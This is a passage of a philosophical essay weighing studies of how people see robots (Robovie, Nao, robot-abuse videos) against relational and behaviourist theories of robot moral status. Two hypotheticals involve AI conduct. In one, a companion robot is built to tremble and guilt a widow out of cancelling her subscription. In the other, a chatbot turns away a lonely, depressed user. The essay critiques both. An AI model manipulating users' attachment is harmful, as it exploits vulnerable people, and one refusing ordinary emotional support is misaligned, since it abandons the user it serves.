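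Reinecke and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They asked about an imaginary superintelligence, not a robot that fetches tablets, and most participants had presumably never experienced relationships like the ones they were judging. People who say they would resist caring for an AI friend may become fond of one anyway. The survey does show that giving an AI a human role such as "friend" or "teacher" doesn't make people accept all the expectations that normally come with the role.

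### How readily people see minds

People see intentions with very little prompting. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students simply to describe the film of moving shapes that Prescott cites, and all but one described the shapes as living things that chased, fought or hid.

Peter Kahn and colleagues tested whether children also think a robot can be wronged. In their 2012 study, 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. Towards the end, an adult interrupted Robovie's turn in a guessing game and put it in a closet. Robovie protested that this wasn't fair and said it was afraid of the dark.

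When the researchers then interviewed the children, 54% said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, 98% said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and all of them thought it was fine to do it to a broom. Most thought that Robovie had feelings, could be their friend and deserved fair treatment, but not that it was entitled to liberty or civil rights. Many were happy for people to buy and sell it. This combination doesn't fit any of the three classes well, because it joins ownership with friendship and with a claim to fairness that an owned servant wouldn't have.

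Robovie had told the children that it was frightened, so the study partly measures whether they believed what the robot said about itself. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to think that Robovie had a mind and deserved fair treatment. This might mean that children grow out of such beliefs, but the study tested each child only once, so it can't show this. Carlson and colleagues point out that people often respond socially to machines without noticing, so asking them directly about a robot's moral standing may miss part of their reaction.

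Adults, too, can easily imagine robots as victims. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) asked 442 Americans to describe how people might treat robots well or badly. Their answers ranged from affirming that a robot is a person to damaging its body or corrupting its software. But because Banks asked for these descriptions, they don't show that the respondents believed a robot could actually be wronged.

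A brief description of a robot's job can also affect how people see its mind. Wang and Krumhuber compared robots described as having a social function with robots described as having an economic one. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) report in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* that people attributed more emotional experience to the social robots and thought them less likely to be harmed. A robot's job is very little evidence of whether it feels anything. If the same effect occurs in shops, the word "companion" on the packaging could lead buyers to assume that a robot has an inner life, even though its engineers never claimed it does.

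### Which features earn concern

Ladak and colleagues tested how much such a description matters compared with a robot's body or behaviour. They ran a *conjoint experiment*, a method from market research, with 1,163 Americans. Each participant read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of 11 possible features, and a computer set the level of each at random. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each feature changed a being's chance of being chosen, averaged over the beings' other features.

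| Change in the description | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent, not at all → great | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions, not at all → great | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions, not at all → great | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans, not at all → great | +17.6 |
| No body → human-like body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage, not at all → great | +12.2 |
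| Uses human language, not at all → great | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously, not at all → great | +10.6 |
| No body → robot-like body | +6.6 |
| Social companionship → scientific experiments | −8.2 |
| Social companionship → work for a business | −9.9 |
| Social companionship → entertainment | −11.5 |

Purpose matters even when the researchers vary the body and behaviour separately, though less than moral judgment or emotional expression. Describing a being as working for a business instead of providing companionship lowered its score by about ten points on average. A human-like body added more than twice as many points as a robot-like one.

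The list also suggests that people's concern for an AI depends partly on how it treats us. Participants cared more about whether the AI cooperated with humans and acted morally than about whether it tried to avoid damage, although avoiding damage seems a better sign that it could be hurt. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and extend concern only to those that seem well-intentioned, which is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

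An important limitation of the method is that participants had to choose one being from each pair, even if they thought harming any machine was as innocent as harming a rock. The figures therefore show which AIs people would put first, but not whether people think they owe AIs anything. The choices were also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. Someone who chose to protect a cooperative AI on a screen might still kick a delivery robot that blocked her way on a busy ward.

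### Watching someone abuse a robot

Carlson and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by staging abuse. They put 80 people into small groups with an actor who pretended to be another participant. Each group imagined a shipwreck, agreed on which items to take in a lifeboat, and gave its answers to either a small humanoid robot called Nao or a laptop showing a similar face. The machine recorded two answers wrongly and apologised. In half the groups the actor stayed neutral, and in the others he insulted the machine, for example by calling the robot stupid.

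Participants noticed mistreatment when the victim was the robot, but not when it was the computer. They also felt more sympathy for the robot and thought it more capable of emotion. Both machines followed the same script, so the difference probably had something to do with the robot's body. But the robot also waved and hid its face as if wiping away tears, so its gestures may have mattered more than its shape. Each condition had only 20 people, and those in the same group watched the scene together, so their answers weren't fully independent.

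A larger experiment, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared reactions to robots of different shapes. It randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the other two, people kicked and pushed either a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid. The paper sometimes describes the humanoid as four-legged and animal-like, but *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the Unitree G1, which is a humanoid. The experiment therefore compared a spider-like robot with two upright ones, and its results don't show how people react to the abuse of a robot dog.

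| Average response | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger that viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt that viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions on webcam | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported more anger about both upright robots than about the spider. The evidence for guilt is weaker than the 2025 paper's summary suggests, because the difference between the humanoid and the spider wasn't statistically significant. Viewers said they were about equally angry at the abuse of the two-legged robot and the humanoid, but the webcam measure detected more anger at the abuse of the two-legged robot and almost none at the abuse of the humanoid.

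The videos differed in more than the robots' shape. The spider took the worst damage and produced the least anger, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the results. But the people kicking the upright robots laughed at them, and viewers may have been reacting to the mockery. A better experiment would show the same person doing the same thing to robots of different shapes.

Viewers' written comments show that the robots' form affected their reasoning. Most people who saw the spider treated the matter as a question of property, and one compared robots to "a house, a guitar, a TV". People who saw the upright robots talked more about bullying and what sort of person would do this. In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues split participants into two halves, those who put relatively more weight on harm and fairness and those who put relatively more on loyalty, authority and purity. Even in the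 second group, about 40% of those who saw an upright robot supported some legal protection. Some participants in both groups said they felt sorry for a robot but insisted it had no feelings.

### What the differences leave open

Setting affects whether people welcome a robot, ignore it or sabotage it, and the hospital studies suggest this depends largely on whether the robot makes their work easier. A robot's form affects people's sympathy and anger, at least when they are watching a screen or sitting at the same table. A description of the robot's purpose can change how much feeling people attribute to the robot. Researchers have mostly studied these influences separately, so we don't know, for example, whether the Danish porters would have spared a robot with a face.

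People also put the same robot in more than one class. The soldiers in Carpenter's study called their robots tools but also grieved for them, and the children in Kahn's study thought Robovie could be both a friend and something to sell. A survey that allowed only one label would have made their views look more consistent than they were.

None of this shows how we should treat robots without a further premise, such as that people ought to treat a thing according to how they class it. That premise has the strange result that it would be wrong to kick TUG in the post-partum unit but acceptable to kick the same robot in the cancer ward. Someone might defend this by claiming that relationships create moral status, but they would need an argument beyond how people behaved in the two wards.

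On the properties approach, these reactions would be evidence of moral status only if they reliably tracked something like the capacity to suffer, and they don't seem to. Nothing suggests that the humanoid in the videos could feel more than the spider, and describing a robot's job differently doesn't make the robot more able to feel.

The findings still help in working out indirect duties, because they help to show which robots people are likely to care about. But Yang and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper and recommend rules against property damage for mechanical-looking robots and broader protection for human-like ones. That makes sense if the law is meant to spare onlookers distress, but if it is meant to protect robots that can suffer, a spider-shaped robot with feelings could get less protection than a humanoid without any.

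## Whether a relationship can give a robot moral status

Most philosophers would say that a delivery robot has the same moral status on a ward where nurses call it their buddy as on one where nurses lock it away. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel are less sure. They doubt that examining the robot alone can settle what people owe it, and they look instead at how it appears to the people who deal with it.

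### Doubts about the properties approach

Defenders of the properties approach reason in a way that Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, reduces to three lines:

1. This robot has a certain property, such as the ability to suffer.
2. Anything with that property has a certain moral status.
3. Therefore this robot has that moral status.

The conclusion follows, but Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. Philosophers disagree about which property matters. Peter Singer, following Bentham, says it is the ability to suffer. Tom Regan says it is being the "subject of a life", which involves having beliefs, desires, memories and an identity that lasts over time. A robot that felt pain but forgot everything a moment later would matter morally on Singer's view, but perhaps not on Regan's. Coeckelbergh remarks that we have no "Book of Values" that gives the answer. Even if we had one,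 and it named the ability to suffer, we might not know whether a robot had that ability, because we can't observe suffering directly.

He also thinks the properties approach explains people's behaviour badly. Owners of Paro, the robot seal, know it is a machine, yet talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it. He says the approach implies that they are simply making a mistake.

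These difficulties are real but smaller than they look. Singer and Regan would agree about a robot vacuum cleaner, which can't suffer and isn't the subject of a life, so their dispute matters only for much more sophisticated machines. Like viewers of Heider and Simmel's moving shapes, Paro's owners needn't believe anything false about what they see. Doubts about whether a robot suffers also apply to dogs and other people.

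Coeckelbergh partly concedes this last point. After criticism from the philosopher Steve Torrance, he accepted that his sceptical argument required absolute certainty, a standard he associates with Descartes and wants to abandon. But without that standard, we can say that dogs very probably suffer and vacuum cleaners almost certainly don't, which is enough certainty for the properties approach.

### Coeckelbergh's social-relational argument

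Søraker proposed a relational theory of moral status in 2006, according to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022). He drew on writing about animal rights and on an East Asian view of the world in which a thing's relationships with other things make it what it is.

In his own version, published in 2010, Coeckelbergh suggested that we start from how people experience a robot in a particular relationship and society, rather than from what the robot is really like. Its features still matter, but only as they appear to us, so we can't sensibly discuss rights for robots in general. We might owe some consideration to a robot that takes part in social life, though less than we owe a human being, and we couldn't work out how much without looking at the relationship. He recommended the same approach for animals, comparing how people relate to pigs on farms with how they relate to their pets before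 asking what kind of animal a pig is.

By 2013 he was worried that "relations" could become one more thing for philosophers to define and measure, with the same problems as properties. He therefore concentrated on how a robot comes to have a moral status in people's eyes. Before the widow asks herself whether her robot matters, her daughter has already called it "the machine" or "your little friend", the provider has given it a voice, and her neighbours have encouraged her or laughed at her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

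1. We know a robot only as it appears to us, never as it is in itself.
2. How it appears depends on our dealings with it and on our language, customs and technology.
3. No way of seeing it is automatically the correct one, and that includes seeing it as a mere machine.
4. Therefore its moral status is not a fact about the robot alone, but grows out of these relations.

The conclusion doesn't follow. We also know mountains only as they appear to us, but surveyors can still find out how high they are. Even if no way of seeing a robot is automatically correct, one of them may still be correct. Coeckelbergh himself says that some ways of seeing a robot are better than others. If one person sees a robot as being in pain and another doesn't, the obvious way to decide who sees it better is to ask whether it is in pain.

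He does not claim that any robot has moral status, and he doubts that robots will ever confront us as other people do. He thinks that when an old person is deeply attached to Paro, we should discuss the relationship rather than the robot's moral standing. That is good advice for a nursing home, and people who think Paro has no moral status can follow it too.

### Gunkel and the face of the robot

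Gunkel reaches a similar view through the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Levinas thought that ethics comes before knowledge, whereas we usually assume that we should find out what something is before deciding how to treat it. When I meet another person, he argued, her "face" makes a demand on me before I have classified her or learned anything about her mind. Levinas limited this to encounters between humans, but Gunkel extends it to animals and machines.

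A review on the LSE blog quotes Gunkel's claim in his book *Robot Rights* that any other entity is "first and foremost experienced in relationship to us". According to the review, he therefore thinks the key question is how the things we meet come to appear to us, rather than whether robots can or should have rights. Loh and Loh summarise a later chapter in which he says that the moral status of robots has less to do with the robots than with whom we include when we say "we".

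Gunkel is probably right that we often respond to something before we investigate what it is. Nobody checks whether a crying baby is conscious before picking it up. But that order doesn't tell us what justifies the response. Suppose a father hears crying, runs upstairs, and finds that the sound came from a television. He was right to run, but he now has no reason to comfort the television. His discovery corrected his first response, which would make no sense if that response had itself given the television a moral claim on him.

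### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

People often group John Danaher with Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, and *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* treats ethical behaviourism and "ethical relationism" as two forms of one position, minimalism. But they disagree about what matters. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that, by wide agreement, has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.
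2. Robots can behave in this way.
3. Therefore it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

He defends the first of these claims as one about evidence. He allows that a dog's moral status may ultimately come from its ability to feel. But we learn that a dog can feel by watching how it behaves, so he thinks its behaviour must be sufficient evidence. If a robot yelps and recoils just as a dog does, we must either accept similar duties to the robot or stop basing our duties to dogs on yelping and recoiling. Those duties might include a duty not to damage the robot, erase its memory or switch it off without a very good reason.

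On Danaher's view, a robot's behaviour has to be consistent to count towards moral status. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot with limited conversation, and the founder of an AI conference joked that she would put her smartphone in a dress and call it Isobel. Danaher would deny the smartphone moral status because it doesn't behave like a person, not because of what it has inside. But he thinks the standard may be fairly low and that robots may soon meet it.

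Unlike the relational approach, his view doesn't make a robot's status depend on anyone's attachment to it. Two robots that behave like the same dog, he holds, have the same status, even if one lives with a family and the other is in an empty warehouse.

Danaher accepts that evidence of caring is not the same as caring, so the question is how good the evidence is. According to *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), the best version of his argument infers whatever best explains the behaviour. Pain is the best explanation of a dog's yelp. But then we should also consider how and why engineers designed the robot, and how its construction compares with a living body. If a company made a robot yelp so that children would be gentle with it, we can explain the yelp without mentioning pain.

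Danaher replies that origins and materials shouldn't matter so much. If you discovered that your loving spouse of twenty years was an alien made of silicon, you would be cruel to stop caring about them. And if parents designed their baby's genes, nobody would think less of the baby.

Both examples are convincing, but neither is much like a commercial robot. Nobody built the alien to look loving, so love is the best explanation of those twenty years. The designed baby has a human brain, which we have good reason to connect with feeling.

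The philosopher Henry Shevlin would compare how a robot's mind works with how human and animal minds work, not just what they do. Danaher rejects this alternative in *What Matters for Moral Status* (2021), but he counts observable brain activity as behaviour, arguing that neuroscientists learn what it means by asking people how they feel. If a robot's internal processing also counts as behaviour, the two positions become harder to tell apart.

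### A robot that suffers alone

Three imaginary cases help to test these views. In one, a company builds a robot that can feel pain, puts it in a plain metal box without a voice, and leaves it in a locked storeroom. A fault then causes it constant pain. Nobody cares about it or remembers that it exists.

The robot's pain matters, and the properties approach explains why. A defender of the relational approach could answer that the robot has a relationship with the company that built it and locked it away. But the company has the same relationship with the mop in the storeroom. If every such relationship counts, relationships can't explain why the robot matters and the mop doesn't. If only relationships in which somebody cares count, the robot doesn't matter until someone opens the door and feels sorry for it. Levinas's idea of the face doesn't help much either, because a visitor might look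 at the metal box and feel nothing.

Danaher's view works better if the robot shows its pain, because that behaviour would count whether or not anybody was watching. It works less well for the silent box. He rejects theories that base moral status on feelings with no outward sign, because nobody could apply them. That difficulty is a good reason not to blame a visitor who walks past the box, but it doesn't make the pain matter less. His broad definition of behaviour might let a technician discover the pain by inspecting the robot's circuits, if scientists ever learn what to look for.

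### A mindless robot that a family loves

In another case, a family has had a robot for fifteen years. The children grew up with it, and everyone would be miserable without it, but it has never felt anything. Coeckelbergh's approach at least allows the family to say that the robot has a moral status in their home.

Every reason to treat the robot well concerns the family, including their memories and their grief. They might keep it in a chair by the window, but it is no better off there than in the cellar, and it loses nothing if they wipe its memory. The robot can therefore be very important to them without being a moral patient. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who criticises the arguments for robot rights, suggests the term "derived moral status" for what our empathy gives to such things. The term is useful as long as we remember that the duties are indirect.

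An ethical behaviourist would ask how we know the robot has no feelings. Danaher discusses philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act exactly like people but have no experiences. He thinks we should treat them as people because nothing could show us they were zombies. If the family's robot behaved just like a person for fifteen years, he would say the same about it. But a robot seal that coos when stroked but never eats, hides or protects an injury doesn't behave much like a seal, so loving it wouldn't make it pass his test.

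### A maker who designs attachment

Suppose the law forbids switching off a robot that people regard as one of the family. The provider of the widow's robot updates it so that its voice trembles whenever she mentions cancelling her subscription. She becomes fond of it and feels guilty about cancelling. Soon the law protects the robot, and she has to keep paying.

This is a serious problem for any view on which appearances or attachments give a robot its status, because the provider controls how the robot appears. Coeckelbergh could reply that the provider is part of the relationship too, and that a relationship based on manipulation is a bad one. That is sensible, but evolution has also given babies large eyes and piercing cries that make adults look after them. If we think the baby's cry gives it a claim and the robot's trembling voice doesn't, the natural explanation is that the baby has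 a property the robot lacks, which is that it needs looking after.

Danaher correctly argues that the purpose for which somebody made a being doesn't reduce its moral status, as we saw with the sheepdog. But he also says that behaviour is deceptive only if further behaviour contradicts it, as when a friend limps into your office and you see him running the next day. This test is surprisingly unhelpful here, because a provider with good engineers could make its robot tremble, plead and sulk with perfect consistency. Counting the provider's plans as evidence solves most of the problem, since they explain the trembling better than fear does.

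### Objections and replies

The most general objection to the relational approach is that a practice cannot justify itself. Slaveholders saw slaves as property, and their language, laws and customs supported that view. Critics ask how the slaveholders could have been wrong if moral status grows out of such practices. Coeckelbergh replies that we can compare ways of seeing others and criticise the bad ones. He also wants philosophers to keep the discussion open, because closing it can itself wrong someone. A relational writer could add that slaves were part of the relationship too, and that anyone who had listened to them would have learned how they saw it.

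This reply works for slavery because slaves had a point of view, which is a property of the individual. A mindless robot has no point of view for anyone to listen to.

Henrik Sætra objects that the relational approach is still centred on humans. Its supporters hope to overcome the prejudice that only humans matter, but they let human reactions decide which robots matter. He adds that people react to what robots are like, so a robot's properties still indirectly affect its moral status. The experiment in which people preferred to protect AIs with human-like bodies supports this point. Others, such as Birhane and van Dijk, openly accept being called human-centred.

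Coeckelbergh can reply that humans are the ones who ascribe moral status, whichever theory they hold. That is true, but a vet also uses human judgment when she decides whether a cow is in pain, and she can be wrong because the pain is in the cow. A theory can leave humans to judge moral status without making that status depend on their reactions.

Kęstutis Mosakas and Müller object that moral status still requires consciousness. Mosakas argues that we therefore have no direct duties to social robots until they are conscious, though we may still have to take them into account in other ways. Müller finds no good reason to give up the usual conditions for moral status, and points out that present AI systems typically contain no individual that could have it. The widow's robot illustrates the problem, because its body is in her flat and its memory is backed up elsewhere, while the language model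 that produces its conversation may also be serving thousands of other people.

Uncertainty about consciousness is a reason to be careful with robots that might be conscious, whether or not anybody likes them. The usual objection is that a rule that depends on consciousness is useless because we can't detect it. But an anaesthetist who isn't sure whether her patient is awake looks for better signs, and may increase the dose in the meantime. She doesn't rely on how other people feel about the patient to decide whether he is awake.

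### Two revisions

The philosopher Anna Puzio thinks relational writers have not been relational enough, because they still rely on concepts designed for separate individuals. Her *eco-relational* approach places people and robots in a wider network that includes animals, plants and the rest of the environment. This partly answers Sætra, since it covers more than a robot's effect on its owner. It might also give the loving family a reason to replace their robot, if its battery uses too much power or its parts are hard to dispose of safely.

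However, we can't tell which members of the wider network can be wronged just from their being part of it. The robot in the storeroom and the mop beside it are both part of the network, and both will end up in a landfill. To explain why the robot deserves to be rescued first, we still have to mention its pain.

A more practical revision comes from Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, who propose a framework called Relate for AI systems in general. It has four principles:

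- Moral consideration comes from relationships, not from verified inner states.
- It should be proportional to a system's capacity to take part in relationships, for example by responding and adapting over time.
- It comes in degrees.
- It should take account of the energy and materials that the system uses.

They then sort systems into tiers, mostly by how the makers designed them:

| Tier | Example | Main duties |
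|---|---|---|
| 0. Tool use | A calculator or search engine | Ordinary product safety and consumer protection |
| 1. Instrumental relation | A program that learns what its user likes | Tell users that it adapts to them, and let them control this |
| 2. Affective relation | A chatbot that remembers its user and responds to her mood | Take responsibility for its emotional effects, and watch for dependence |
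| 3. Deep bond | A system sold as a companion | Prepare users before changing its personality, and protect vulnerable users |

The widow's robot would probably belong in tier 3. The duties fall on developers, platforms and regulators, and most are meant to protect her. Pasandi and Pasandi support these duties with the case of Replika, citing a Harvard Business School study in which posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the posts on Replika's Reddit forum after the companions changed. This supports Lange's call for advance notice of major changes, though it doesn't show how many users became ill.

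Relate also deals fairly well with the manipulative maker. A company that designs its product to create attachment moves the product to a higher tier and takes on more duties. But the tier 3 rules restrict the removal of relationship features, and a company could use this as an excuse to keep harmful ones. Pasandi and Pasandi report that Luka changed Replika after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Under the tier 3 rules, Luka might have argued that its users' attachment prevented it from complying quickly.

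They admit that their first principle could lead to "moral inflation", with people granting moral standing to every robot vacuum cleaner with a name. They answer that only sustained and responsive relationships reach the higher tiers. However, they concede that the line between tiers 1 and 2 isn't sharp and that nobody has yet developed a reliable way to assign systems to tiers.

As a theory of moral status, Relate is less successful. Pasandi and Pasandi don't claim that any present AI is conscious, and they say moral consideration shouldn't depend on consciousness. But to justify "precautionary moral consideration" in tier 3, they argue that wrongly denying status to a potentially conscious being would be worse than wrongly granting it. That argument depends on the chance that the system is conscious, which doesn't increase because a user has grown fond of it. A system with no name and no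 users might be just as likely to be conscious, yet it would be in a lower tier. They also say wrongly granting status risks only unnecessary caution, but in an emergency like the one Schwitzgebel describes, it could lead to a person's death.

### What a relationship can add

Any view on which a relationship alone makes a robot a moral patient fails in the three cases. Such a view gives the suffering robot too little moral consideration, can't explain what anyone owes the loved robot for its own sake, and lets the manipulative maker create moral status. Ethical behaviourism does better, but only if we allow evidence about how and why engineers built the robot. It then becomes a way of finding out whether a robot has the properties that matter for moral status.

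A more modest relational view is still defensible. A relationship can change what particular people owe a being that already has moral status. Parents owe their own daughter care and support that they don't owe the girl next door, although both girls matter equally. Similarly, if the widow's robot could suffer, everyone would have a duty not to hurt it, but the widow might also have a duty to find it a good home if she had taught it to rely on her.

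In 1997, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued that both properties and relationships contribute to the moral status of living things. Coeckelbergh objected that we can't simply add relationships to a list of properties, because the two approaches rest on different ideas of what individuals and societies are. The modest view avoids at least part of this problem by using properties to determine whether anyone can wrong the robot, and relationships to help determine who owes it what.

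Relationships can also help people learn about a robot's properties. Coeckelbergh rightly complains that philosophers rarely ask the people who live with robots, and someone who has spent years with one might notice a change that an engineer would miss. But she learned to recognise pain from people and animals, and a robot, unlike most of them, may have been designed to fool her. If she thinks that her robot has started to suffer, we should take her seriously enough to investigate, and check whether the provider has just updated the robot's software.

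## Whether context should settle the class

A nurse who finds the widow's robot beside a patient's bed gets little help from a theory of moral status. If the robot has no mind, she owes it nothing for its own sake, but she still has to decide whether to treat it as hospital equipment or as something like the patient's friend. Saying that this depends on context doesn't settle the question, because "context" can mean several things, and the same robot can fall into different classes depending on which one is meant.

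### What "context" can mean

Suppose that the provider advertises the robot as a companion for older people, and the daughter lends it to the hospital. "Context" could then refer to any of these:

- The maker's intended use. The provider built the robot to keep people company, so it is a companion even on the ward. ISO's draft vocabulary classifies robots by intended use.
- The task and the institution. The hospital uses it to carry water and remind patients about their tablets, so there it is an assistant.
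- The user's own relationship with the robot. It is a companion to the widow, but an appliance to a nurse who has hardly noticed it.
- The user's vulnerability. A patient with dementia may believe that it loves her, which is a reason not to give it to her as a companion, however much she enjoys it.
- The practice of a community. In Japan a temple held funerals for Aibo robot dogs, while people elsewhere might put them out with the rubbish.

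An old man who spends three weeks on the ward might come to think of the robot as his friend while the hospital lists it as equipment. Context doesn't settle who is right, but we may not have to choose a single label. Context can still settle a good deal about how to behave around a robot, with different contexts mattering for different decisions. If the robot spills hot tea on him, we need to know what the provider built it for and what job the hospital gave it. Whether a nurse should warn him before it leaves depends on how attached he is, and how she explains it depends on what he can understand.

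### The relational norms model

The most detailed account of how a relationship shapes expectations comes from Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. They are interested in roles, which can follow people from one institution to another. Your boss is still your boss when you meet at the supermarket. They distinguish four functions that a relationship between two people can serve:

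- **Care:** they help each other according to need, without expecting a particular favour in return.
- **Transaction:** they exchange benefits and keep track of them, so that neither exploits the other.
- **Hierarchy:** one has more authority than the other, in a way that benefits both.
- **Mating:** they are sexual partners, and may raise children together.

The survey of 432 Americans asked about four norms, which concern care, transaction, hierarchy and sex. For each role, people may expect a relationship to serve each of these functions or expect it not to, and either expectation can be strong or weak. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from an earlier American study. Participants thought that siblings should care for each other a great deal, with little transaction or hierarchy between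 them, and felt strongly that they should not have sex. They expected less care between a boss and an employee, but more transaction and hierarchy.

These expectations predicted how other participants would judge actions. Participants judged refusing a reasonable order to be worse in relationships with strong hierarchy, and ignoring someone's emotional needs to be worse in those with strong care. The four norms predicted these judgments better than closeness or kinship did.

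Earp and colleagues apply this to machines with an imaginary conversation. A user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and that she should look for help elsewhere. This reply would be a serious failure in a mental health app, but it may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor.

The model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether those expectations are right. Expectations also differ between places and change over time. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may help each other without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city block may expect very little. Patients once expected to do as the doctor told them, and many now expect to share the decision. The model can describe both arrangements, but we need a separate argument that the newer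 one is better. Likewise, even if most families expected a care robot to obey every order, we would need a separate argument that it should.

### When one side is a machine

Earp and colleagues assume that AI systems won't be conscious or able to suffer in the foreseeable future. On that assumption, a machine can fill only part of a human role.

Care becomes one-sided because the widow can't look after her robot. It needs electricity, but nothing is good or bad for it. It can help her at any hour without getting tired, and in that respect it may do better than a friend. But a friend's attention is valuable partly because the friend could have given it to someone else, and the robot's help may stop when the payments do. Designers also face an awkward choice about whether the robot should keep reminding the widow that it doesn't care about her. The reminders may hurt her, but without them she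 may tell it things she would tell only someone who cared about her.

Transaction is largely between the customer and the provider, because nobody can do a robot a favour. The widow might still feel that she owes the robot something for its help and reciprocate by sharing more information or buying an upgrade, which benefits the provider.

A robot is hard to fit into a hierarchy, whether as a superior or a subordinate. Someone with authority over others should be able to take responsibility for how she uses it, and a robot can't, even if a patient obeys it. A good human assistant sometimes refuses an order and answers for the refusal. An engineer can program the robot to refuse if the widow asks for a second dose of her tablets, but a person will have to answer for the refusal if it was a mistake. In mating, a machine can simulate desire but can't feel it.

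The provider complicates all four functions. Earp and colleagues compare it to an insurance company behind a doctor, where the insurer's interests may differ from both the doctor's and the patient's. A provider also has more control than an insurer. When Luka changed Replika, it altered the norms of an existing relationship, removing sex but leaving care. Parents who dismiss a nanny would normally prepare their child for the change out of love, but a provider has no reason to prepare users unless it expects to gain. This supports Lange's worry about outsiders who can revise a relationship.

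Earp and colleagues developed the model mainly for conversational AI, but they say it also covers robots because it is about roles rather than bodies. Most of it does apply to robots. A robot that comforts, advises or takes orders raises the same expectations as a chatbot in that role, and it usually has a provider too. But the model barely covers people who have no relationship with the machine, and robots affect such people much more than chatbots do. The Danish porters, for example, got stuck behind a robot assistant they hadn't asked for. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, add that a machine with a body can injure people and record what happens in private rooms. An owner can also lend or sell a robot, which moves it from one relationship to another.

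### The widow's robot in four situations

Assuming the widow's robot has no mind, the table shows what people owe and who should be responsible for the robot in each place it goes. The third situation adds a grandson, who considers the robot his grandmother's friend, while the daughter considers it a machine.

| Situation | What people owe the user | What they owe the robot for its own sake | Who answers for it |
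|---|---|---|---|
| At home with the widow | The truth about what it is, reliable reminders, privacy, and warning before its manner changes | Nothing | The provider for its software, and the daughter for any settings she changes |
| On the ward | Safe care, confidentiality, and a nurse to turn to | Nothing | The hospital first, then the provider for faults in the software |
| When the relatives disagree | Respect for how the widow wants them to treat it in her home | Nothing | Whichever relative acts on his or her own view |
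| At the wipe and resale | For the widow, a conversation beforehand and a chance to keep her records. For the buyer, a working robot without other people's secrets | Nothing | The daughter for the sale, and the provider for any records on its computers |

Some of the robot's good qualities at home become faults on the ward. At home it asks about the widow's late husband and remembers what she says. If it asks a patient about his marriage while a visitor is listening, or repeats to him what the last patient told it, it is behaving like a companion where he needs a discreet assistant. The hospital should be the first to answer to him because it put the robot there, and he shouldn't have to work out which company wrote which part of the software.

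The relatives can both be right about the robot's role, since it can be a friend of sorts to one person and an appliance to another, but they can't both be right about its moral status. If the grandson says that switching it off would hurt his grandmother, the daughter should listen even though she sees only a machine, because his claim is about the grandmother. But his affection for the robot is not evidence that switching it off would hurt the robot itself. If he trusts its advice about tablets because he thinks of it as a friend, he shares the blame when the advice is wrong.

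Ownership and companionship conflict most at the resale. The daughter owns the robot and may sell it, but she does not own her mother's confidences in the same way. She can clear the robot's own memory, but only the provider can delete the backup. After that, the stranger can give the machine a completely different role, perhaps reading recipes aloud in a café.

If the robot had a mind, every "nothing" in that column would change. It would be wrong to hurt it at home, on the ward or in the café without a very good reason. And if it were a person of the kind Petersen imagines, it would be wrong for the daughter to sell it at all.

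### A minimum that context can't lower

This suggests a way to combine the properties of a robot with its context:

1. A robot's own properties determine its moral status, and so the least that everyone owes it.
2. No context can lower this minimum.
3. Context gives the robot a role, which determines what else people owe, mostly to one another.

The proposal extends the modest relational view, on which a relationship can add to what particular people owe a being but can't create its moral status. It deals well with the earlier test cases. The robot that suffers in the storeroom still gets the minimum, even though it has no role. For the mindless robot that a family loves, the minimum is nothing, but its role gives other people reason not to damage it.

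The way we treat animals shows how demanding the second step is. One rabbit may be a child's pet, another a laboratory animal and a third raised for meat, though all three feel pain in much the same way. People often let an animal's role decide how much its pain counts, and they might do the same with robots that could suffer. This is a reason to doubt that people would follow the proposal, though not an objection to the proposal itself.

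The third step is slightly misleading because it suggests that a role only adds duties to the minimum, when the minimum can also rule a role out. If a bomb-disposal robot felt terror and pain, soldiers couldn't meet the minimum and still send it towards a bomb as usual. They would need the kind of justification they need for risking a dog, or perhaps a person.

It is less clear what context can settle when a robot's status is uncertain. Context doesn't change the chance that the robot can suffer, but it does change how much harm caution could do. A nurse with time to spare can move such a robot gently, but she should shove it out of the way if it is blocking the door while a patient's heart has stopped.

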